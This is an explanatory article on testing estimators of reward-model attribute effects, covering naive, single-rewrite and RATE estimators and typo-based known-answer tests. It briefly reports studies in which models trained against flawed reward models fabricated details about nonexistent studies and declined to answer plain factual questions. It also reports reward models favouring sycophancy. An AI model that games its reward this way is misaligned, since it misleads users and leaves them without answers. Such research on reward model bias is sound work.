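# Testing estimators of attribute effects on synthetic data with known causal effects

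## What an attribute effect is and why its estimate cannot be checked directly

A reward model is a program, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train and evaluate language models, and researchers want to know what the scores depend on. One way to measure this is to estimate an attribute effect, which is how much the score would change, on average, if a single property of a response, such as its length or sentiment, changed and nothing else did. Researchers have several methods of estimating attribute effects, and these can give quite different answers for the same reward model. The true effects are unknown, so the estimates cannot be checked against them. Researchers therefore first test a method on synthetic data, which has been created or altered so that the true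 effect is known in advance.

### Reward models and what they reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training adjusts the model until the chosen responses tend to score higher. In the standard version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the scores $R(x, y_1)$ and $R(x, y_2)$ of two responses to a prompt $x$ imply that a judge would choose the first with probability

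$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2))}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change the result, so a score of 3.2 means little by itself. Developers use the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of training that makes high-scoring responses more likely. They also use them to pick the best of several candidate responses and to compare finished systems.

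He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *RewardExplainer* that scores show which response a reward model ranks higher but not which features of the response made the difference. Nobody wrote those features down, and in training the model learns whatever set the chosen responses apart, including things that no annotator meant to reward.

There is good evidence that this happens. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including one at the top of a standard leaderboard, and found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). On school mathematics problems, an older model gave higher scores to wordy correct answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, gave them such low scores that short wrong answers could outscore them. Adding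 an expression of uncertainty to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Systems trained on the scores pick up such habits. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models against two reward models, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to specific details stated confidently, the other to displays of diligence. Models trained against the first invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes. Those trained against the second did not answer 67% and 98% of plain factual questions, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Both reward models had the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 0.798, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

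### The naive estimator and confounding

An attribute is a describable property of a response. Most work in this area treats it as binary, with $W = 1$ if the response has the attribute and $W = 0$ if it doesn't. The label can also depend on the prompt, since a recipe is a helpful reply to a question about cooking but not to one about history.

The obvious way to estimate what an attribute does to the score is to label a set of responses, average the rewards of those that have the attribute, and subtract the average for those that do not:

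$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, w^i = 1} R(x^i, y^i)}{n_1} \;-\; \frac{\sum_{i:\, w^i = 0} R(x^i, y^i)}{n_0}.$$

The dataset holds $n_1$ responses with the attribute and $n_0$ without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), who introduced the RATE estimator in *RATE*, call comparing these two groups the naive method. They explain its flaw with a case in which negative responses happen to contain more typos.

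For example, suppose a reward model ignores sentiment, gives every film review 5 points and subtracts 2 if the review has typos. The dataset has 100 positive reviews, 10 of them with typos, and 100 negative reviews, 60 of them with typos. The positive reviews average 4.8 points and the negative ones 3.8. The naive estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is therefore 1 point, but the true effect is zero. A dataset a thousand times larger with the same proportions would give the same estimate with a narrower margin of error.

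Statisticians call this confounding. Typos are an off-target attribute here, meaning a property of the response other than the one under study. They bias the estimate because they accompany negative sentiment in the data and also lower the score.

Such comparisons are still used. For each prompt in its test set, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) samples 64 responses that agree with the user's mistaken view and 64 that correct it, scores them all with public reward models, and counts how often the agreeing responses have the higher mean. Fixing the prompt improves the comparison by removing differences between prompts, but agreeing and corrective responses still differ in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that sycophancy is associated with shorter responses, so a gap in mean reward could be partly due to brevity. Wang and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They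 estimate that 14% to 30% of the undeserved reward in their experiments is associated with length, but note that this estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting.

### The effect itself

The quantity that people actually want needs a definition that does not mention the correlations in a particular dataset. The standard one comes from the statistics of potential outcomes. For each response, imagine two versions: $Y(1)$, which has the attribute, and $Y(0)$, which lacks it, with style, topic, grammar and everything else identical. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Reber and colleagues define the attribute effect as the average treatment effect, or ATE, which is the mean difference in reward within such pairs:

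$$\text{ATE} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))].$$

$X$ is the prompt, and the expectation $E$ averages over the population of prompts and responses from which the dataset comes. In the film review example, the positive version of a negative review with typos has the same typos and the same score, so every difference is zero and the ATE is zero.

Two narrower averages restrict the same difference to part of the population:

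$$\text{ATT} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 1],$$
$$\text{ATU} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 0].$$

The ATT, the average effect on the treated, is averaged over the responses that have the attribute. If the attribute is helpfulness, the ATT measures how much reward the helpful responses would lose on average if they became unhelpful. The ATU, the average effect on the untreated, measures how much the unhelpful responses would gain on average if they became helpful. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the share of responses in each group.

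These numbers are equal if the attribute has the same effect on every response. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, explains that the ATT and the ATU differ when both the effect and the frequency of the attribute vary across groups of cases. In Farahat's example of LinkedIn job postings, the pay premium for remote work is largest in industries where remote jobs are rare, so the average effect is larger for jobs that are not remote (0.21 log points, or about 23%) than for those that are (0.14, or about 15%).

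The same can happen with reward. Suppose long responses earn 2 extra points when the user asks for an explanation and none when the user asks for a single fact. Each kind of request makes up half the prompts, and 80% of the explanations but only 20% of the factual replies are long. Explanations then make up 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones, which gives an ATT of 1.6, an ATU of 0.4 and an ATE of 1.0. All three correctly describe the effect of length. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) suggests using the ATE for a change that would reach everyone and the ATT when the treated cases are typical of any that will ever receive the treatment.

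The lecture notes *Potential Outcomes* give an identity that shows how all this relates to the naive estimator. Written for rewards, with $\pi$ for the share of responses that have the attribute, the difference in means that the naive estimator targets equals

$$\text{ATE} + \big(E[R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 1] - E[R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 0]\big) + (1 - \pi)(\text{ATT} - \text{ATU}).$$

The term in large brackets is the confounding, which is the gap in reward that would remain between the two groups if no response had the attribute. It accounts for all of the spurious point in the film reviews. The last term is easier to overlook, but in the length example it would make the naive estimator return 1.6 and miss the ATE by 0.6 even if all the short versions scored alike. A researcher who compares an estimate with a known effect therefore has to say which average the estimate is meant to match, or a correct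 estimator may look wrong.

### Why nobody observes the true effect

The definition requires both versions of every response, but a dataset contains only one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: one cannot observe the same unit both with and without the treatment. For example, a pupil who spends a year in a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year in the old one. Holland contrasts this with a light switch. Flicking it on and off seems to show both outcomes, but only because people assume that nothing else in the room changes.

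Reward models fall between Holland's examples. Scoring is like the switch, because anyone can run the model on any text as often as they like. But we don't have the true counterfactual for each response, the version that differs only in the attribute. If we did, we could calculate the effect by subtracting one score from the other.

Researchers can ask a language model to produce the twin by changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone, and the rewrite estimators do this in different ways. However, rewriters change other things too. Reber and colleagues print an example in which the original is a casual answer about video games, written without capital letters, that begins "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". The instruction was to make it longer. The rewrite is longer, but it is also capitalised, more formal and differently worded. The reward model ArmoRM scored the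 original 0.117 and the rewrite 0.155. The researcher wants to know how much of that increase is due to length, but cannot work it out from these two scores.

Reber and colleagues write the error of a rewrite as

$$\epsilon_w^i = R(x^i, \text{Re}(y^i, w)) - R(x^i, y^i(w)),$$

the score of the rewrite $\text{Re}(y^i, w)$ minus the score of the true counterfactual $y^i(w)$. Anyone can compute the first term. The second requires the text whose absence made the rewrite necessary. They conclude that the quality of counterfactuals "has no ground truth" and that judging it comes down to reading the results, which they found not too difficult. Reading works well enough for seeing whether the sentiment flipped. It is a weaker check on small shifts in tone or grammar, and they say as much.

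Random assignment, the usual remedy in medicine, is hard to apply to attributes of text. A researcher can randomly tell a language model to write either a kind response or an unkind one, but, as Reber and colleagues observe about work of this type, nothing ensures that the two responses share their other attributes. Because only the instruction is randomized, the effect of kindness can be mixed with the effects of anything else the instruction changes.

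### The estimator, the reward model and the label

Whether an estimator is right does not depend on whether the reward model is good. If a reward model adds points for padding, a correct estimator gives a large effect for length. A large effect need not be a fault in the reward model either. Longer responses often contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* treats part of the correlation between reward and length as a genuine sign of informativeness. Fein and colleagues require that wordiness alone should not lead a reward model to rank a wrong answer above a right one, but they do not require reward to be neutral about length in general. A reward model could fail their standard even if every estimate of its attribute effects was accurate.

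An attribute has an effect only if it is meaningful for the text. Reber and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. A user asks how to fold clothes uniformly, and the reply asks whether the clothes should be "always the same size" or "perfectly square". The reply has little or no sentiment, yet the procedure labelled it negative, then had a language model rewrite it as positive and back to negative. The final version asks about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Sentiment has no true effect here for an estimator to recover. Holland's framework excludes such cases by requiring that each unit could have received either treatment. To avoid the problem, Reber and colleagues inspect samples and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

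The attribute also depends on how the instruction is worded. Making a response "more helpful" is a different change from making it more helpful by adding relevant information, and the two may have different effects. Even when the attribute is clear, its labels can be wrong. In Farahat's job postings, a language model missed 55% of the remote jobs, the missed jobs paid more than the ones it identified, and the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too low. Checking only the postings the model had labeled remote would have revealed almost no errors.

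### Fixing the answer in advance

Other fields that estimate causal effects also cannot observe the counterfactual outcome, so they test their methods on artificial data. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this practice is essential but acknowledge that designers tend to unintentionally build data that favour their own methods. *CausalProfiler* (2025), which presents a generator of such datasets, acknowledges that synthetic evaluation cannot replace real data but considers it the only reliable way to obtain true counterfactual answers. *RealCause* (2020) warns that a ranking of estimators on simulated data may not hold on real data.

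In a known-answer test, the experimenter runs an estimator where the true attribute effect is known beforehand, for instance zero, and compares the estimate with the true value. The estimator receives the prompts, the responses, their labels and access to the scores, as it would in ordinary use, but nothing that reveals the true value. The experimenter usually repeats the comparison many times, under conditions chosen to make a bad estimator fail, such as a strong correlation between the target attribute and an off-target one. The experimenter can set the true effect by picking an attribute that should have no effect on the score, writing the effect into the score itself, planting it in the data used to train a reward model, or building it into the process that generates the texts.

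## The rewrite estimators and the assumptions a test must probe

The rewrite estimators use a language model, the rewriter, to write the missing text in each counterfactual pair. They differ in which two texts they compare, and this determines which of the rewriter's mistakes affect the estimate.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose a reward model scores every text as

$$R = 2W - 3T,$$

where $W = 1$ if the text has the target attribute and $T = 1$ if it contains typos. Half the texts have the attribute, and 60% of those contain typos. The texts without the attribute contain none. The rewriter changes $W$ as instructed, but it also fixes any typos, whichever way it is changing $W$.

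The true effect is 2 for every text, so the ATE, the ATT and the ATU are all 2. The naive estimator gives 0.2, because the texts with the attribute average 0.2 (60% score −1 and 40% score 2) and the others score 0. This figure and the later ones for this example are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published tests.

### Comparing a text with its rewrite

Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for the text that the rewriter produces when told to give response $y$ the attribute value $w$. Let $r^i$ be the score of the original response $y^i$, and $r^i_w$ the score of its rewrite $\text{Re}(y^i, w)$. The single-rewrite estimator subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, using the original as one of the two:

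$$\tilde{\tau}^i = \begin{cases} r^i - r^i_0 & \text{if the original has the attribute}, \\ r^i_1 - r^i & \text{if it does not}. \end{cases}$$

The average over all texts estimates the ATE. The averages over the texts with and without the attribute estimate the ATT and the ATU.

In the example, the texts with the attribute average 0.2, and their rewrites, which have neither the attribute nor typos, score 0, a difference of 0.2. For the other texts, the rewrites score 2 and the originals 0, a difference of 2. The estimate of the ATE is halfway between these differences, at 1.1. This is closer to the truth than the naive estimate, but it misses nearly half the effect, because removing the attribute also removed typos, which offset most of the resulting drop in score.

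These errors sometimes offset each other. If 60% of the texts in both groups had typos, the estimator would give 0.2 for the ATT and 3.8 for the ATU. Both are badly wrong, but the estimate of the ATE would be exactly 2. A single-rewrite estimator could therefore pass a test in which typos are equally common in both groups, the groups are the same size and the experimenter checks only the ATE.

### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

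Reber and colleagues credit Nikolaos Ignatiadis with suggesting that they rewrite a rewrite to check whether rewrites are perfect counterfactuals. The second rewrite restores the attribute's original value, so with a perfect rewriter the text would have the same score as the original. In the example, texts with the attribute would score 1.8 points higher on average after both rewrites than they did originally, which shows that something other than $W$ has changed.

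RATE uses the second rewrite for the estimate itself. It compares the first rewrite with the second and ignores the original's score. Algorithm 1 in *RATE* takes a labelled dataset, a reward model and a rewriter. Let $r^i_{01}$ be the score of a response after one rewrite that removes the attribute and a second that restores it, and $r^i_{10}$ the score after one rewrite that adds the attribute and a second that removes it. The algorithm has four steps:

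1. Count the $n_1$ responses with the attribute and the $n_0$ without it.
2. Rewrite each response that has the attribute to remove it, then rewrite the result to put it back. Average the differences in score:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{i:\, w^i = 1} \big(r^i_{01} - r^i_0\big).$$

3. Rewrite each response that lacks the attribute to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it:

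$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{i:\, w^i = 0} \big(r^i_1 - r^i_{10}\big).$$

4. Weight the two averages by the sizes of the groups:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1 \hat{\tau}_{\text{ATT}} + n_0 \hat{\tau}_{\text{ATU}}}{n_1 + n_0}.$$

In the example, RATE scores only rewritten texts, none of which have typos. Texts with the attribute score 2 and texts without it score 0, so all three estimates are 2.

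With real texts, the second rewrite can change the estimate considerably. Lengthening the casual answer about video games raised its score from 0.117 to 0.155. When the rewriter, GPT-4o, shortened the long version again, the score fell only to 0.147. The single-rewrite difference is 0.038 and the double-rewrite difference is 0.007. Most of the gain remained after the shortening, so it probably came from something other than length, unless the final text was still longer than the original. Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from this dataset. Averaged over the eight, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.002. Eight texts are far too few to establish how length affects the reward model's scores, but they show how much the estimate can depend on which pair of versions is compared.

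Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rounds of rewrites of 25,000 film reviews. Their rewriter did not see the prompt, which they consider a limitation for attributes that depend on the prompt, such as helpfulness.

### Why the errors cancel

To explain when RATE works, Reber and colleagues treat a response as a function of three things:

$$Y = Y(W, Z, \xi).$$

$W$ is the target attribute. $Z$ stands for the off-target attributes that rewriting does not change, such as topic or language, and $\xi$ for those it may change, such as grammar and word choice. In the example, typos belong to $\xi$.

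They make one assumption about the rewriter and one about the reward model. The rewriter must replace $\xi$ with a random draw from a single distribution, $P_{\text{Re}}$, whatever text it receives and whichever way it changes the attribute:

$$\text{Re}(Y(W, Z, \xi), w) \overset{d}{=} Y(w, Z, \tilde{\xi}), \qquad \tilde{\xi} \sim P_{\text{Re}}.$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The idea is that GPT-4o, for instance, puts its own grammar and phrasing in place of the author's every time. The reward, for its part, must be a sum in which $\xi$ has a term of its own:

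$$R(X, Y) = R_\xi(X, \xi) + R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z).$$

The proof that RATE is unbiased is short. Take a response with the attribute, $y = Y(1, z, v)$. Its first rewrite is $Y(0, z, \tilde{\xi})$ and its second is $Y(1, z, \tilde{\tilde{\xi}})$, where $\tilde{\xi}$ and $\tilde{\tilde{\xi}}$ are independent draws from $P_{\text{Re}}$. The expected difference in score is

$$\big(R_{W,Z}(x, 1, z) + E[R_\xi(x, \tilde{\tilde{\xi}})]\big) - \big(R_{W,Z}(x, 0, z) + E[R_\xi(x, \tilde{\xi})]\big) = R_{W,Z}(x, 1, z) - R_{W,Z}(x, 0, z).$$

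The two expectations cancel because both draws come from the same distribution. The right-hand side is the true effect for this response, since the true counterfactual pair shares the same $v$ and $R_\xi(x, v)$ drops out of that difference too. Averaging over the responses with the attribute gives the ATT. The same argument gives the ATU for responses without it, and the weighted average of the two is the ATE. If the reward is bounded and the dataset is a random sample from a population with both kinds of response, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses.

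Reber and colleagues call these conditions merely sufficient, and the proof also works under weaker ones. The two draws need only have the same average reward. Typos could lower the reward more in an essay than in a chat message. This would break the additive formula but would not bias the estimate, because both rewrites of an essay carry the same average penalty. RATE's assumptions also allow the attribute's effect to vary with the prompt. For example, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

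### When the reward does not add up

The trouble starts when the effect of the attribute depends on something that the rewriter changes. Suppose the reward model subtracts a further point if a text has both the attribute and typos:

$$R = 2W - 3T - WT.$$

The attribute now adds 2 points in a clean text and 1 point in a text with typos. Since 30% of all texts have typos, the true ATE is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.7$. RATE still gives 2, because it never scores a text with typos. The error is larger for the ATT, which is now 1.4, and more data would not reduce it.

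The estimate of 2 is the effect of the attribute in texts that read as if the rewriter had written them. Someone who plans to use the reward model on the output of a similar language model may prefer that number. But it differs from the effect in the population that the dataset came from, so the designer of a test has to choose between the two. RATE's error is 0.3 if the designer calculates the true effect from the original texts, and zero if the designer calculates it from the rewritten texts.

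### When the direction of the rewrite matters

Return to the original reward, $2W - 3T$, and add half a point for polish. None of the original texts is polished. The rewriter adds polish whenever it rewrites towards $W = 1$ and removes it whenever it rewrites towards $W = 0$. Every pair that RATE compares now consists of a polished text with the attribute and an unpolished text without it, so the estimate is 2.5. In general, if $m_1$ is the average of $R_\xi$ after a rewrite towards $W = 1$ and $m_0$ the average after a rewrite towards $W = 0$, RATE's expected output is

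$$\text{ATE} + (m_1 - m_0).$$

The table gives the corresponding results for all three estimators.

| Case | True ATE | Naive | Single-rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Typos cost more when $W = 1$ | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Polish depends on direction | 2 | 0.2 | 1.35 | 2.5 |

RATE has the smallest error in every row only because the original texts have so many typos. If they had none, the single-rewrite estimator would give 2.25 in the last case, and RATE would still give 2.5. The single-rewrite estimator would benefit there from using the unpolished originals for half of its comparisons with $W = 1$.

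The failures can also offset each other. If typos lower the score more when $W = 1$, and rewrites towards $W = 1$ happen to be 0.3 points worse in other respects, RATE gives the correct 1.7, so one correct estimate is weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

Comparing the scores of rewrites cannot expose an error that depends on direction. A reward model that gave 2.5 points for the attribute and none for polish would assign every rewrite in the example the same score as the model that gives 2 and 0.5. More rewrites, or a third and fourth round of rewriting, would not distinguish the two models. An experimenter who knows the true effect is 2 can see the error immediately, which is a strong reason to test RATE on data with a known effect.

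### When the second rewrite differs from the first

RATE also assumes that the first and second rewrites have the same average error. Suppose instead that the true effect is 2 and polish builds up, so that each rewrite adds half a point whether it adds or removes the attribute. For a text that starts with the attribute, the version with the attribute has been rewritten twice and the version without it once, so RATE gives 2.5. For a text that starts without the attribute, the version without it has the extra rewrite, so RATE gives 1.5. If the two groups are the same size, the estimate of the ATE is 2, which is correct. If 80% of the texts start with the attribute, the estimate is 2.3.

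A test on balanced groups that reports only the ATE would miss this. An experimenter could find it by comparing the ATT and the ATU each with its true value, or by changing the share of texts with the attribute. Unlike dependence on direction, it also makes the average scores of first and third rewrites differ. These averages should be equal because both rewrites of a text aim at the same attribute value.

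Some indirect evidence suggests that successive rewrites differ. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in a row. The paraphrases settled into alternating between two small clusters of similar texts, and switching models or prompts between rounds disturbed the pattern only slightly. If rewriting behaves like paraphrasing, a first and a second rewrite may come from different clusters. This would matter for RATE only if a reward model scored the clusters differently, which the experiment did not address.

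The issue matters most when all the texts start with the same attribute value. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's method to study how reward models respond to length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model amplified one of these features in a base response, then rewrote the result into a new base response. This is the ATU half of Algorithm 1, so there is no second group to offset any polish that builds up over the rewrites.

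They also summarised the pairs differently, by counting how often the amplified version had the higher score. The proof of unbiasedness does not cover this count. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 to the score of every response, and rewriting adds an error of either +1 or −1 to each difference with equal probability. The differences are then 1.1 or −0.9. Their average is still 0.1, but the amplified version scores higher only half the time, whereas with perfect rewrites it would always score higher.

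### Evidence that direction matters

Reber and colleagues report that language models with safety training are less likely to follow an instruction to make a text less helpful than one to make it more helpful. Anyone who uses these models to reduce helpfulness therefore has to check that the rewritten text is less helpful.

A shorter example from their paper shows both errors that cancel and errors that may not. The original text is "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" The longer rewrite spells out both abbreviations and uses the phrase "the last occasion on which you drew a comparison". Shortening that rewrite changes the phrase to when "you last" compared the two but leaves the abbreviations spelled out, so the error of expanding them is in both rewrites and cancels. The stiff phrasing is only in the longer rewrite. It could be part of what "longer" means or an error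 that depends on the direction of the rewrite, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The example of length in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has the same ambiguity. The base response is a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise. The long version mentions cortisol and suggests at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day, so it contains more jargon and information as well as more words. If shortening it also removes the jargon and information, RATE will include their value in the effect of length.

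To measure the quality of rewrites in each direction, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs of responses and had GPT-5-mini add a behaviour to the lower-scoring response or remove it from the higher-scoring one. Two language models then graded each edit from 1 to 10. To get a high grade, an edit had to make the intended change and preserve everything else as far as possible. The table shows the average grades for three ways of rewriting.

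| Rewriting method | Judge | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Direct instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Guided by quoted evidence | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Guided by quoted evidence | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Random edit | GPT-5-mini | 3.17 | 1.82 |
| Random edit | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.33 | 4.21 |

The direct method is the closest to what the rewrite estimators do, and both judges gave it lower grades for removing a behaviour than for adding one. Removal may be harder because it can mean rebuilding a paragraph, while an addition may take only one new sentence. But the additions and removals started from different responses, so the gap could also come from the texts, and GPT-5-mini was grading its own work. The random edits serve as a control because their author did not know which behaviour was the target. GPT-5-mini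 graded them 1.35 points lower for removal, almost the same as its gap of 1.41 for direct rewrites, so much of that gap may have nothing to do with how hard it is to remove a behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini graded random edits higher for removal, so the starting texts are a less likely explanation for its gap of 1.01 for direct rewrites.

The gap shrank to about 0.3 when the rewriter worked from quotations that showed where the behaviour occurred. That method also kept only behaviours that were clearly present in one response and absent or much weaker in the other, so easier cases may partly explain the smaller gap.

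Even a clean measurement of this kind would not show whether RATE's errors cancel. A low grade can mean that the attribute is still there or that other things have changed, and these affect the estimate differently. If one in ten rewrites towards $W = 0$ left the attribute in place, RATE would give 1.8 in the typo example instead of 2. If the rewriter removed the attribute but also altered the tone, the result would depend on whether tone affects the reward model's score.

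The grades also don't show whether an unintended change raises or lowers the reward. A rewriter that fixes typos in both directions would lose marks for both rewrites, but RATE would be exactly right. One that adds a little polish in one direction and removes it in the other might receive a 9 for both and still bias RATE by half a point. RATE is unbiased only if the average reward for the unintended changes is the same in both directions, and a judge who does not know what the reward model rewards cannot assess that. The grades are more useful for finding rewrites that need a closer look, such as removals that leave the attribute in place.

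### Rewriting the same original in both directions

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy define their pairs in another way. They rewrite the same original once towards each value of the attribute and take the difference

$$R(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)).$$

Both texts are one rewrite away from the original, so polish that builds up with each rewrite affects them equally. The rewriter's errors can also depend on the original text, as long as their average effect is the same in both directions. If the polish depended on the direction of the rewrite, it would not cancel, and the estimate in that example would again be 2.5.

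Every original already has one of the two values, however, so one of the two instructions requires no change to the attribute. In the typo example, the estimate is 2 if the rewriter always fixes typos, because both texts are then clean, or if it never fixes them, because both texts then keep them. But if it fixes typos only when it changes the attribute, the estimate is 1.1, the same as with the single-rewrite estimator. If it also fixed typos in half of the texts that needed no other change, the estimate would be 1.55. Errors cancel only if the rewriter treats the rest of the text the same way whether or not it has to change the attribute.

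To save money, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy usually skip the rewrite towards $W = 0$ and use the original in its place, reasoning that most originals lack the attribute. This turns their method into a single-rewrite estimator and loses the cancellation. It also weakens the contrast when many originals already have the attribute. One of their attributes was telling a user who believes in a conspiracy theory that staying vigilant shows responsible scepticism. Rewriting raised the share of responses that did this from 33.1% to 99.9%, so if the effect were the same for every response, the estimate would capture only about two thirds of it. For long, multi-sentence bullet points in TikTok ideas, the share rose from 29.7% to 77.3%, and the estimate would capture less than half.

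Since they can't count on errors cancelling, they try to keep the errors small. They instruct the rewriter to leave even mistakes alone unless the new attribute requires a change, and their search avoids attributes that would need major edits. They also use rewriters from three companies and look for effects that appear with more than one. Agreement between rewriters helps rule out the quirks of a single model but not tendencies that all three share. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a clean separation between the intended attribute and other changes. The difficulty depends on the attribute. A rewriter can put three spaces between words without changing the words, so a single rewrite is probably enough for that. Adding the vocabulary of cognitive psychology without changing the tone is much harder.

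If a label is wrong, RATE can also rewrite a text that already has the target attribute. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a response is labeled as lacking positive sentiment although it calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The first rewrite changes the description to "wonderful" and the second changes it to "disappointing". The original scores 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051. The single-rewrite estimator compares the two positive texts and gives a difference of 0.002, while RATE compares a positive text with a negative one and gives 0.052.

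## Tests that use an attribute expected to have no effect

The simplest known effect to test against is zero. An experimenter picks an attribute that should not affect the score, arranges the data so that the attribute is correlated with something that does, and checks whether the estimated effect stays near zero. This requires no special reward model and very little artificial text. Reber and colleagues ran two such tests on RATE, and a third, similar experiment where the true effect was unknown.

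### Typos in reviews that start with a vowel

The first experiment uses film reviews from the website IMDB, and the target attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel, and repeated the experiment with typos in a growing share of the words. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored every text as a response to the prompt "Write a movie review:". Typos should lower a reward model's score and the opening letter should not affect it, so Reber and colleagues expected the true effect of starting with a vowel to be near zero at every typo rate.

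They print the scores of two reviews from the version with typos in 30% of words.

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The first review opens "It wsa great to see smoe". To make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o cut the opening to "Great to see some", and it also corrected the typos without being asked. The second rewrite restored "It was" but not the typos. If these two reviews were the whole dataset, the naive estimate would be −2.4. The single-rewrite estimate would be −1.0, the average of −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second. The RATE estimate would be −0.05, the average of 0 and −0.1.

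In the full experiment, too, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typo rate rose, while the RATE estimates stayed near zero.

Suppose the typos lower the average score of the affected reviews by $c$, GPT-4o's corrections recover a share $f$ of that loss, and a share $\pi$ of all reviews start with a vowel. If the opening letter has no effect and the two groups are otherwise alike, the naive estimate should be $-c$ and the single-rewrite estimate $-\pi f c$. Both become more negative as $c$ grows. RATE should give zero even if GPT-4o misses some typos, as long as the second rewrite leaves the same ones in place. In one printed example, GPT-4o's two rewrites both correct the first sentence but leave everything from "aMny ealry reviewers" onward unchanged. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.052 and each rewrite 0.062.

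### Why the opening letter might matter after all

Reber and colleagues expected the effect in this experiment to be zero, but they did not build the data to guarantee this. A rewriter can rarely change the first letter of a review without changing the first word, and that word might have an effect of its own. In the printed samples, GPT-4o changed "Probably" to "Arguably" and "Boy" to "Oh boy", and moved "ultimately" from the middle of a sentence to the front.

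Reward models can be surprisingly sensitive to single words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as the answer. One small model gave 4.56 to "LOVE", 4.34 to "love" and less than −9 to many other words. The models also tended to overvalue common tokens. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered prompts and responses in ways that should not change which response is better. These changes often reversed which response leading reward models scored higher. Paraphrasing the texts with a language model reduced the accuracy of a reward model with standard training by 5 percentage points on ordinary chat comparisons and 11.8 on safety comparisons.

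This doesn't show that vowels matter. Neither study included FsfairX, and a one-word answer is the whole response, while the opening word is a tiny part of a review. Sensitivity to particular words would also average out unless words that start with vowels tend to score higher or lower than the rest. They might, since a few words such as "I" and "It", or "The" and "This", are common openings, but any such effect is probably small compared with the 2 points that the first review gained from its rewrite. The expected zero is therefore accurate enough to show that the naive estimator is badly wrong, but not to determine whether a RATE estimate of −0.05 is an error or a real effect.

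### How an estimator can pass without working

An estimator that always returned zero would pass this test perfectly. RATE would always return zero if its rewriter left every text unchanged, and a milder form of this problem appears in the data. Reber and colleagues print ten sample reviews from this experiment with their rewrites. All ten rewrites that should start with a vowel do so, but three of the ten that should start with a consonant do not. For example, "Up until the last 20 minutes" became "Until the last 20 minutes".

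In those three cases, RATE compares two texts that both start with a vowel. Ten reviews are too few to estimate how often this happens. But if it happened in 30% of pairs across the dataset, RATE would miss about 30% of any real effect of the opening letter. This experiment could not reveal that error, because the effect is expected to be zero and missing 30% of a zero effect doesn't change the estimate.

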